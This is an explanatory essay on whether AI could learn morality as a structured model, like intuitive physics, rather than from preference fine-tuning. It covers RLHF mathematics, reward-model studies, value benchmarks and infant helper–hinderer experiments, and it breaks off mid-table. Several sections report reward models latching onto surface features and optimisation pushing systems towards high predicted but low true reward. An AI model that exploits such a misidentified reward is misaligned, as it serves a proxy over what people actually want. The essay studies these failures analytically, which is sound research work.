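# Could AI Learn Morality as a Structured Model of the World Rather Than as a Preference?

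## The proposal and its comparison with intuitive physics

AI developers commonly shape the behaviour of language models by preference fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model to give the answers that people, or another model, rate higher in comparisons. A different proposal is that an AI could learn right and wrong in roughly the way people learn everyday physics. Someone who has never seen a particular cup still knows that it will fall when the hand under it moves away, because they can combine what they know about objects, support and falling. Under the proposal, a moral judgement about an unfamiliar situation would similarly come from a few early expectations and a stock of reusable parts. The proposal draws on developmental psychology and computer models of human judgement, and much depends on how similar moral knowledge is to physical knowledge.

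Such a learner would have to judge cases like this one correctly. A man is struggling with a locked door, and someone hands him the key. This is kind if he lives there and wrong if he is a burglar, though the action looks the same and the man gets what he wants in both cases. The difference is whether he has a right to go in. That is a morally relevant feature, meaning a fact about a case that bears on what ought to be done in it. Other facts can also change the verdict (the judgement or choice that a person or model reaches). The giver may have honestly mistaken the burglar for the owner, or the house may be on fire with a child inside, in which case even a stranger should have the key.

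Suppose a system has learned only that people approve of handing things to someone in difficulty. It will praise the giver when the man at the door lives there, but also when he is a burglar. If its trainers then teach it to disapprove whenever a burglar is involved, it will condemn someone for helping a burglar who has locked himself out of his own flat. When the system praises the giver for helping the resident, it shows moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, whatever the cause. Moral competence is the ability to reach such outputs because of the considerations that make them appropriate, which here requires keeping track of whose home it is.

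Under this proposal, competence of this sort would come from a world model, an internal representation of what exists and how it behaves, which can be used to predict new cases. The model would need core priors, which are expectations that are present very early in life, or built into a learner, and that guide later learning. It would also need compositional structure, so that it computes a judgement about a whole case from reusable parts such as agent, goal, cause and harm. Both ideas come from research on how people understand objects, where the evidence is much older and stronger than any available for morality.

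### How people predict what objects will do

Intuitive physics is the everyday, untaught ability to predict how objects move, fall, block and support one another, and it starts early. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) argues that children learn so fast because they begin with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which cover places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) reduces the object system to three principles. An object moves as one connected and bounded whole (cohesion), travels along an unbroken, unobstructed path (continuity), and affects another object's motion only when the two touch (contact).

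These principles are very general. None is specific to cups, and five-month-olds seem to have no separate system for foods, animals or tools. Infants this age also keep track of only about three objects at a time.

Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. The usual design shows an infant one kind of event repeatedly until interest drops, then shows one of two endings. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), which adapts such studies into a test for machines, explains that the impossible or senseless ending typically looks more like what the infant has already seen than the sensible ending does. An infant who reacted only to how things look should therefore look longer at the sensible ending, but infants tend to look longer at the impossible or senseless one.

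In one of Spelke's examples, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the block to reveal either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. If the rod had been still, the infants' looking rose equally for both, as if they had formed no view about the hidden part. If its two visible ends had been moving together, the infants took it for a single rod. In another experiment, two quite different toys came out alternately from behind one screen, and infants were no more surprised to find one toy there than two. These early expectations therefore depend much more on motion than on appearance.

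Looking time is weaker evidence of what infants expect than textbook accounts suggest. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, compared how six-month-olds responded to an object that was simply new and to one that had been covertly switched for another. Looking time rose in both conditions, and only social looking, an infant's glances towards another person, distinguished them. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports the finding in its title, based on the pupil responses of nine- to ten-month-olds. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes a continuing dispute over whether long looks reflect expectations about physics, responses to features of the display, or a wish to explore. Because no single looking-time result is decisive,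 the case for early object knowledge rests on agreement between methods. Studies of reaching gave the same answers as studies of looking in Spelke's laboratory, and newly hatched chicks show some of the same abilities.

Three principles are not enough to tell whether a pile of dishes is about to topple. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes a more detailed account and tests it on adults. In this account, the mind contains something like the physics software in a video game. It builds a rough three-dimensional scene out of objects, with their positions, shapes and masses. Because eyesight is imprecise, it makes several slightly different versions of the scene. It plays each version forward in small steps, applying gravity, friction and collisions, and uses the results to judge what will happen. The process is approximate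 and favours speed over precision.

Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, a later review by several of the same researchers, write one step of this as

$$s_{t+1} \sim \Phi(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the scene at a given moment, $\Phi$ is the engine, and the sign between them means that the next state is drawn from a range of possible ones. A question about the scene is a function $Q$ applied to a state. To judge how likely a tower is to fall, the model starts from $N$ versions of the scene, runs each to its final state $s^{(i)}$, and takes the average

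$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q\big(s^{(i)}\big)$$

with $Q$ as the share of blocks that fell.

A model like this can handle new cases because $s$ contains the details of the particular tower, $Q$ contains the question (will it fall? which way?), and the engine $\Phi$ stays the same. A person who looks at a stack of dishes can say that an iron skillet on top would be worse than a paper plate, without having seen either one put there, because changing the weight of one object changes one entry in $s$ and nothing else. A learner that had stored only pairs of pictures and outcomes would need new examples for each such change.

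### From falling objects to helping and hindering

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues extend the idea from human physics to machine learning. They contrast learning as finding patterns that predict the right label or the highest reward with learning as building a model of how things work, then using it to explain, imagine and plan. They favor model-building, and propose that machines start with intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, two kinds of "start-up software" found in young children. They do not say that either must be innate. Their argument only requires that these abilities be present early, since a child who already has them brings them to every later task.

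Their best-known illustration is Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping across moving ice floes. A neural network that learned the game from pixels and score played for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional who had practised for about two. These figures don't show what AI can do now, because they describe a mid-2010s network that learned each game from scratch. Even before the paper came out, improved versions had nearly matched the professional's score, though they still needed far more practice. The paper's point about goals has lasted better. A person who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by just a little. The network had learned what to do for only one purpose and would have needed retraining for any other.

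Lake and colleagues do not treat morality as a separate topic, but their discussion of intuitive psychology includes an example close to the case of the key. Agent A is moving towards a box, and agent B gets in the way. Infants and adults are likely to see B as hindering A. A rule based on a simple cue would produce the same judgment by counting it against an agent if it stops another from completing its path. But if A is a known villain, blocking him seems good. If the box contains something harmful that A does not know about, B is protecting A. If A knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, B looks paternalistic. Each variation requires another exception, so the rule becomes more and more complicated.

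They favour inverse planning instead, which means inferring an agent's goals and concerns by asking which ones would have made its action sensible. An observer who works this way represents what A wants, what A believes, what is in the box and what B knows. A change to the story changes one of these, so she needs no list of exceptions. In one task that Gandhi and colleagues built from infant research, an agent fetches a key to remove a barrier in front of an object it wants. At test, an observer who has understood the earlier scenes should expect the agent to go for the key only if the barrier is really in the way, because the key is a means to an end and its use depends on the rest of the scene.

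The box example makes it easy to miss a gap in this comparison. With intuitive psychology as a model of people, an observer can infer that the giver of the key is helping, that the man wants to get in, and that he means to take the silver. The observer must still judge whether the help was *wrong*. This last step may well be the hardest part of morality, whereas in physics it is trivial, because counting fallen blocks takes no theory.

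In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling consider extending Lake and colleagues' approach to morality. They find it promising for studying how people actually reason with concepts like fairness, duty and blame, rather than how people ought to reason. To blame someone is to see them as an agent who could act on purpose and foresee the consequences. Moral concepts therefore already rely on intuitive psychology, and a machine that shared this basis might be able to justify its decisions in terms that the people affected would understand.

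Burr and Keeling are also unsure whether moral reasoning needs the rich models that Lake and colleagues have in mind, which reconstruct the hidden causes of what a person observes, much like a small scientific theory. Much of moral reasoning may rely on fast habits and rules of thumb. People may also get much of their guidance from their surroundings. Once a society has settled which rules count as law, people have a reason to follow them without understanding the arguments behind them, and they can respond to a colleague's frown instead of working out what to do. For example, a hotel clerk who gives room keys only to people whose names are on the register acts rightly nearly every time without thinking about burglary.

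The clerk's rule fails when someone not on the register needs the key because a guest behind the door has collapsed. Burr and Keeling acknowledge that rules of thumb tend to work only in narrow settings and can make people respond to things that should not matter, such as how far away a person in need is. Their doubt is therefore compatible with the proposal, which is mainly about unfamiliar cases. But it weakens the assumption that people who usually behave decently must have a moral theory in their heads.

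### The argument in seven premises

Neither paper sets the proposal out as an argument. Put as one, it has seven premises.

1. Preference fine-tuning leaves open why the approved answers are good. A model can learn which answers people favour without learning the considerations that make them right.
2. People's physical knowledge reaches new cases because it rests on core priors and on parts that recombine.
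3. Human moral judgement is built in the same way, from early expectations and from parts such as agent, goal, cause and harm.
4. There is something for a moral model to be right or wrong about, as there is for a model of falling objects.
5. An AI can acquire a moral model of this kind.
6. An AI that has such a model judges new cases better than one that lacks it.
7. An AI that has such a model also acts on its judgements.

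If all seven premises hold, then an AI could gain moral competence from a structured model, and developers would have good reason to aim for that instead of relying on ratings alone. The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. It could be true even if premise 3 is false, because a machine might achieve a kind of moral understanding that people lack. The human case shows that learning morality this way is possible and gives some idea of how. Premise 4 is more important to the argument. If only somebody's approval makes a moral verdict correct, then a perfect moral model is a perfect model of approval, and the contrast with preference fine-tuning mostly disappears. Premise 7 matters more for safety than for knowledge, because an AI might know whose door it is and fail to act on that knowledge when it hands over the key.

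### Does physical knowledge rest on priors and recombinable parts?

Premise 2 makes two claims, and the claim about parts has the better evidence. In five experiments, Battaglia and colleagues asked people to predict what would happen in computer-drawn scenes, then compared the average answers with those of their simulation model. For each experiment they also built reduced versions of the model that left out uncertainty about the scene, the weight of the blocks, or obstacles on the table. The figures below are correlations between the model's answers and people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

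| What people judged | Full model | Crippled model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no uncertainty) |
| In which direction? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no uncertainty) |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores weight) |
| In which direction, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores weight) |
| Which colour of block falls off if someone bumps the table? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles) |

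When the researchers removed a single part of the model, it stopped matching people's answers on scenes where that part made a difference (right-hand column). This would be expected if people also represent weight and obstacles separately and combine them as the scene requires. Practice explains little of this pattern, since people did not improve during the first experiment, and a second group, who never learned whether they had been right, gave almost the same answers.

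The experiments were small, with 13 people in the first and about ten in each of the others, though every person judged many scenes. The model had three adjustable settings, for blurred vision, stray forces and relative weight. The researchers fitted these in the early experiments and mostly kept them for the later ones, but they raised the stray-force setting for the bumped table. This is a modest amount of tuning for such a range of questions.

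People might instead use a method that takes less computation than simulation, such as judging from surface features of the tower like its height. Battaglia and colleagues tried combinations of such features, refitting them for every experiment, but these still predicted people's answers less well than the simulation did. People might also rely on memory. Smith and colleagues report that a weighted average of just 50 past collisions is enough to match people's judgments of which of two colliding objects is heavier. But blocks can be stacked in far too many ways to remember, and people have no trouble judging towers they have never seen.

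A pattern-matcher trained on far more data is a stronger rival than either. Lake and colleagues discuss PhysNet, a Facebook network that matched people at judging whether towers in real photographs would fall. It needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer that one question about towers of two to four cubes, so it does little to weaken the claim that people use a general model of physics. Its success does show that correct verdicts on a narrow set of cases are weak evidence of a general model, and this applies to moral tests too. Later video models that learn physics from footage are a fairer comparison.

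Reasoning by rules is the remaining alternative to simulation. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be about as flexible as simulation, provided that they describe physical behaviour seen across many kinds of scene. If people reason with such rules, that would count against Battaglia and colleagues' particular engine but not against premise 2, since general rules about support and collision are also parts that recombine. The moral proposal therefore does not have to claim that people run mental simulations of right and wrong.

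The claim about priors is less secure. Adults have spent decades among falling objects, so experiments on adults cannot show that their skill goes back to expectations they had in infancy. The infant studies show that some expectations come very early, perhaps by two months, but not that later knowledge requires them. The case for priors therefore rests mostly on an argument. Smith and colleagues treat learning physics as a search among possible engines for the $\Phi$ that best explains what the learner has seen. If any function may serve as $\Phi$, the search is hopeless. It becomes manageable if the learner assumes that the world consists of lasting objects with properties, moving under regular laws, and only has to fill in the details. That is a good reason to think that *some* starting assumptions are necessary, but it leaves open which ones, and whether evolution has to supply them or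 early experience can.

For an AI, the distinction may not matter much. A machine could get its starting assumptions from its designers or from earlier training on something else, and Lake and colleagues accept either. The most defensible form of the premise is therefore that physical knowledge applies to new cases because its parts can be recombined, and that a learner needs some prior assumptions to find the right parts from limited experience.

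Intuitive judgements about new cases can still be wrong, however. One tower in the first experiment was perfectly but delicately balanced. The simulation model wrongly predicted that it would collapse, because nearly every slight variation of it does, and people made the same mistake, rating it among the least stable. Across the whole set of towers, which was difficult, people's average accuracy was 66 per cent. Kinzler and Spelke similarly point out that core knowledge in general can mislead. The principles of cohesion, continuity and contact do not hold at the smallest and largest scales that science can probe, and the most serious errors may come from a further system they suspect exists, which sorts people into "us" and "them". If moral judgement also has core priors, this may be one of them, and an AI that learned all the human priors would then apply the same bias to every new case.

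People can overcome such errors in physics because they can see what actually happens. After each trial of the first experiment, participants saw what the tower did, since a physics program can compute it. Smith and colleagues give this as one reason physics is a good subject for study, and note that a comparable standard is difficult or impossible to find in social reasoning. We can watch the man with the key go inside and look up whether he lives there, but neither observation shows that giving him the key was wrong unless something already connects the facts to the verdict. Premise 4 has to specify that connection.

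## What preference training teaches a model

According to premise 1, preference fine-tuning does not specify why the approved answers are good. AI researchers use "preference" for three things that matter differently here. It can refer to a kind of data, which records people's comparisons between pairs of answers. It can also refer to a target, when developers want a model to do what people like, or to a training objective, when a program adjusts the model to maximize the predicted approval of its answers.

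A language teacher might show a pupil pairs of sentences and tick the better one in each pair. The pupil is supposed to learn grammar from these comparisons rather than the teacher's tastes. Under the moral proposal, any number of comparisons can likewise serve as evidence about right and wrong, but what people like is not the target and predicted approval is not the objective.

### From comparisons to a trained model

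The standard form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They then collect comparisons, in which a labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the choice records only which one the labeller thought was less bad.

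Next, the developers fit a reward model, which scores how likely an answer is to be preferred. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it produces a single number instead of text. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these scores to people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, a labeller is equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores 2 higher, the labeller picks A with probability 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero that could separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones.

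To fit the reward model, a program adjusts it to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over all the comparisons. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. The labeller's reasons do not appear anywhere in this formula.

Finally, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, includes the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In symbols, the program looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

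$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that pursues it too hard gets worse. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly. They solve the same optimisation problem with the same data, so what follows applies to them too.

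### Two explanations that fit every comparison

Suppose developers use this method to teach a model when to hand over a key. In every training comparison, someone who has a right to go in is struggling with a locked door. In 88 per cent of the comparisons, labellers prefer the answer that gives the person the key.

A reward model could fit these data by learning that handing over keys is good, and score the helpful answer 2 points higher whoever is at the door. It could also learn that advancing an innocent person's goal is good, and add the 2 points only when the person has a right to enter. Both versions make the same prediction for every comparison in the data, so they have the same loss, and more comparisons of this sort would not separate them. Their predictions differ only for the burglar. The first version still predicts a 0.88 probability that labellers will choose to give him the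 key. The second adds no points for helping him, so its prediction falls to 0.5, or lower if it also subtracts points for aiding a burglary.

A learner with a structured moral model faces the same tie. Write $H_{\text{goal}}$ for the explanation about innocent people's goals, $H_{\text{key}}$ for the one about keys, and $D$ for the comparisons. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H_{\text{goal}} \mid D)}{P(H_{\text{key}} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_{\text{goal}})}{P(D \mid H_{\text{key}})} \times \frac{P(H_{\text{goal}})}{P(H_{\text{key}})}$$

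and the first fraction on the right is 1, since both explanations fit the data equally well. If the learner started out thinking $H_{\text{goal}}$ nine times as likely as $H_{\text{key}}$, it will think so at the end as well. It gets the burglar right only because of its priors.

The learner needs a prior expectation that approval depends on what people are trying to do and what they have a right to do. A general prior for simple explanations would favour the rule about keys, because it is shorter. This is a serious demand on the proposal, since a learner can have the right parts (agent, goal, right of entry) and still not use them.

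Before preference fine-tuning, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including a lot about burglars, and this may make it more likely to learn the better explanation. So premise 1 claims only that comparisons alone do not determine which rule a model learns, not that preference fine-tuning always teaches the wrong one. This weaker claim is very hard to dispute.

### How reward models break such ties

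Robotics offers a clean test because researchers can control every feature of a scene. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. On new scenes with the same colours, the resulting reward model ranked the right action higher 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 54 per cent, which is about chance. A version that used camera images fell to 17 per cent, which means it mostly ranked actions by colour. For pushing a cube, however, the reward model without images still scored 99 per cent after a swap, so a model does not always learn the wrong feature when two features always occur together in training.

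Each comparison shows only which option won, which is at most one bit of information. Hwang and colleagues therefore added a reason, "the cube is larger", and trained the model so that the feature named in the reason accounted for the preference. Accuracy on the swapped picking task rose to 82 per cent, against 60 per cent for a similar model without reasons. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy still reached 78 per cent. Without reasons, more comparisons of the same kind made little difference. The labels and reasons were artificial and contained no mistakes, so people's real explanations would probably help less. The result still supports keeping comparisons as data, since a little information about *why* one option won made them much more useful.

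Language models can make the same mistake. In one experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model was trained to pick the odd one out from five foods. Four of the foods in each training list always came from the same category, such as fruit, so choosing whatever was not a fruit worked perfectly. On lists drawn mainly from other categories, the model often did no better than chance, probably because it had learned to pick the food that was not a fruit rather than the one unlike the rest.

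Perfect ties like these are rare in practice, and partial ties are less severe because some of the data can break them. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured how much harm a partial tie does. They used a dataset of answers scored separately for truthfulness and for following instructions, and created an artificial labeller that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instructions the rest. They then varied how closely the two qualities went together in training. The last column of the table shows results under a distribution shift, which means the model was tested on cases that differed from its training cases. In these test cases, answers that were better on one quality tended to be worse on the other.

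| Correlation between the two qualities in training | Accuracy on similar cases | Accuracy when the correlation is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on familiar cases would not notice anything wrong. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, close to the value in the third row. In principle, more data would solve the problem when the correlation is imperfect, but the rarer the informative cases, the more data it takes.

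In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used one group of labellers who judged helpfulness and another who judged harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, as in the public dataset behind the experiment, all three reward models predicted a group's choices on the other group's prompts with less than 55 per cent accuracy. Accuracy improved as the two groups' prompts overlapped more. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking people for their reasons and choosing comparisons that separate features that usually occur together. For the key, this would mean writing some cases with burglars, and some where a burglar is locked out of his own flat.

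The optimisation step can make a wrong guess more harmful. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that optimising a mistaken reward pushed a system away from the situations in its training data, towards behaviour with high predicted reward and low true reward. Reinforcement learning thus tends to produce the cases where two explanations make different predictions. In language models the misleading feature is often a shallow one, such as length or style, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats as a main reason poor answers get high scores.

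### Do language models favour values or surface features?

Cubes and fruit have no moral content, so they don't show how a language model breaks a tie between a value and a surface feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by pairing eleven values, including justice, keeping faith and not doing harm, with surface features such as formal or informal language. Human raters had confirmed that the features seemed shallow compared with the values.

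In one example, a user is choosing between AI tools for reviewing contracts. They always pick the tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects its past errors and always works the same way. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the researchers swap the surface features, so the tool that avoids harm never adapts and the one that corrects its errors does. The language model then has to predict which tool the user will pick. Its score is the share of cases in which its prediction follows the value (here, avoiding harm) rather than the surface feature (adapting). A score of 1 means it always follows the value, 0 means it always follows the surface feature, and 0.5 means no leaning.

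The average across nine models and more than 100,000 trials was 0.30. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason step by step before answering, and explicitly telling them to go by the deeper value.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Standard question | Told to follow the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
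| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Every model leaned towards the surface feature. Seeing 40 choices instead of five made no difference, as expected when every choice contains the same tie. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The value reflected in the user's choices mattered more than model size. When that value was tradition, the average was 0.51.

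A score of 0.30 does not mean that these models get 30 per cent of moral questions right, because the examples support both predictions equally. Neither prediction is an error in logic, and someone who has always chosen adaptable tools may want an adaptable tool. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable choice. They also did not test people on the same task. In their checks on human judgement, participants already knew which value the user held, and 91 per cent of their predictions matched it. The low scores in the last column are harder to justify, because there the instruction made clear what to follow. The models did well when the researchers named the values involved, so the difficulty seems to be inferring a value from a series of choices.

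The benchmark also does no fine-tuning. The models see the choices in their prompt, so the test measures the leanings they already have from all their earlier training. These leanings decide a tie, and in 2025 they were mostly wrong for the proposal's purposes. Models from late 2026 are far more capable than these nine and may well do better, but the results within this group give no reason to expect that from size alone.

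### Is approval the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward model that perfectly predicted people's choices would still be the wrong goal. They criticise a set of assumptions they call "preferentist". On this view, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, and being rational means maximising expected utility, where utility measures how well those preferences are satisfied. An AI system should therefore satisfy its user's preferences or, if it serves many people, some total of their preferences.

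One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that preferences are not basic. Preferring A to B only means ranking A higher, and people arrive at such rankings from reasons and values. Without those, nobody can tell how the ranking should extend to a new case. Even an ordinary value like helpfulness depends on inverse planning, because an action helps someone only if it serves their goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another where possible, and then chooses. The proposal needs this kind of compositional structure, but a single reward score keeps only the end result.

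A single score is also a poor way to represent options that people cannot rank, such as staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent this only as a score difference of zero, the same as for two identical cups of tea. The two cases differ because a small discount on one cup would be enough to decide between the teas, but a small discount on the plane ticket would not be enough to decide whether to move.

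Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons. People adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and a system that aims to satisfy people's preferences could do so by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Adding up many people's preferences does not remove what is wrong with them either. If most labellers do not notice a certain form of discrimination, a model trained on the majority view will not treat it as harmful.

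Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these arguments are stronger against the theory than against what developers do. Labellers usually judge answers by a standard, such as whether they are harmful or how well they follow the instructions, rather than saying what they want for themselves. Their choices "merely serve as data" from which a machine can learn an approximation of that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would explicitly aim for standards that suit a system's role, such as those of a good assistant. They accept reward models for narrow jobs like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

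Part of premise 1 remains true even if labellers already apply a moral standard, because their verdicts differ from that standard when they make mistakes. Suppose a story about the man at the door contains a clue that he is a burglar, but most labellers miss it and approve of giving him the key. A model that maximises predicted approval can then be expected to give keys to burglars when the clues are easy to miss. A learner that uses the same comparisons as evidence about who has a right to enter can treat these approvals as errors, provided it has some independent grasp of that right.

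### The case for learning from preferences

The best argument for comparisons is that people know more than they can say. Lambert points out that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and that nobody can capture complex human values in a single formula. Most people can tell which of two messages to a grieving friend is kinder, but few could state a rule for choosing it. If designers wrote a moral model from theory, it would miss much of this tacit knowledge. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback carries over to new domains far better than training a model to imitate sample answers. One plausible reason is that the feedback applies to whole answers and shows the model what to avoid as well as what to do. The proposal can accept these points because they concern preferences as data.

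The argument from authority is a greater challenge because it defends preferences as a target. People live with the consequences of their choices, and a patient is entitled to refuse an operation even if a wise observer would choose otherwise. Developers who replaced people's preferences with their own moral model would impose their views on everyone else. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want to avoid such domination by basing AI systems' decisions on agreements that the people affected would endorse.

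This authority has limits, however. The patient may refuse the operation because it is her own body, but the burglar's wish to get in counts for little because the house is somebody else's. Deciding whose preference should prevail requires a judgement about rights, which can't be derived from the preferences alone. A good moral model would still give people's choices a great deal of weight, especially about their own lives. An AI system that didn't would be a bad assistant, even if it reasoned well about cases like the burglar's.

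A further practical defence is that no leading developer now relies on comparisons alone. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as one part of a longer process, concerned largely with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Other parts include rewards for answers that a program can check, prompt-specific scoring guides, and training that shapes a model's character. Levine and colleagues describe Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, then trains on the improved versions. In Deliberative Alignment, the model learns to reason about written policies before it answers. Such methods give a model some of the reasons that bare comparisons leave out, and experiments have begun to test how far the lessons carry over to new cases.

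Premise 1 is therefore true of preference fine-tuning but not of everything that now goes into a model. But written principles do not remove the tie entirely. The last stage of Constitutional AI fits a reward model to comparisons that an AI system has judged against the principles. A principle might forbid helping with burglary, but if no prompt involves a burglar, the reward model can still fit every comparison by learning that handing over keys is good.

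## What infants show about early moral expectations

A learner that sees only which answers people prefer needs an earlier leaning to treat goals and rights as more important than keys. According to premise 3, people have such leanings from infancy, and moral judgement grows out of them. The main evidence is social evaluation, which means liking or disliking an agent because of how it treated someone else. Researchers measure it by watching which of two puppets infants reach for or look at. Much of the case goes back to one puppet experiment from 2007, and psychologists still disagree about whether its result is real.

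### The climber on the hill

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom described the experiment in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). The main character, a red wooden disc with large plastic eyes called the climber, started at the foot of a hill that rose gently and then steeply. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, explains how the puppeteers made the climber seem to want to reach the top. They fixed its pupils so that it always gazed uphill. It went up the gentle slope easily, then tried the steep one twice, getting a third of the way the first time and two thirds the second, and coming back down each time. It slowed as it climbed and sped up as it fell, as if it were struggling against gravity.

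On the third try, another shape intervened. In one version, the helper bumped the climber up twice from below until the climber reached the top and bounced up and down as if pleased. In the other, the hinderer bumped the climber down twice from above, and the climber rolled end over end to the bottom. Each infant watched the two events in turn until its interest had dropped to a set level. An experimenter who did not know which shape had helped then offered the infant both shapes and noted which one it touched first.

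All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. If the infants had chosen at random, the six-month-olds' result would occur about once in 4,000 experiments, and a result at least as strong as the ten-month-olds' would occur about once in 480.

To check whether infants simply like things that push upwards, the researchers showed new groups a red disc without eyes that never moved by itself. One shape pushed it smoothly up the hill and another pushed it smoothly down, and the infants took the two shapes about equally often. *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core* (Woo, Tan and Hamlin, 2022) reviews further versions with a neutral bystander. Infants preferred the helper to the bystander and the bystander to the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things, looked longer at the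 bystander than at the hinderer but did not look longer at the helper than at the bystander, so a dislike of hinderers may develop before a liking for helpers.

### Bouncing or helping?

Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the climber bounced only after it had received help. Babies may enjoy the bouncing and reach for whichever shape they saw with it. Scarf's group made new videos that varied when the climber bounced. When it bounced at the top after being pushed up, ten-month-olds chose the helper. When it bounced at the bottom after being pushed down, they chose the hinderer. When it bounced both times, they chose at random.

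Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the climber in these videos no longer seemed to want to go up. Its pupils were loose, so gravity turned them downhill for much of the show. It moved up and down at the same speed, kept rising between the helper's bumps, and started down before the hinderer had touched it. An infant who cannot tell what the climber wants cannot judge who helped or hindered it, and may respond to the bouncing instead.

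Hamlin later tested the two explanations against each other with 98 infants aged 6 to 11 months. About half saw videos from one of the two original groups. The rest saw new films, which differed only in whether the climber gazed uphill and whether it bounced and rolled.

| Videos | Climber's gaze | Bounces after help? | Infants who took the helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamlin's originals | Fixed uphill | Yes | 20 of 24 |
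| Scarf's originals | Loose | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| New films | Fixed uphill | No | 19 of 25 |
| New films | Loose | Yes | 12 of 25 |

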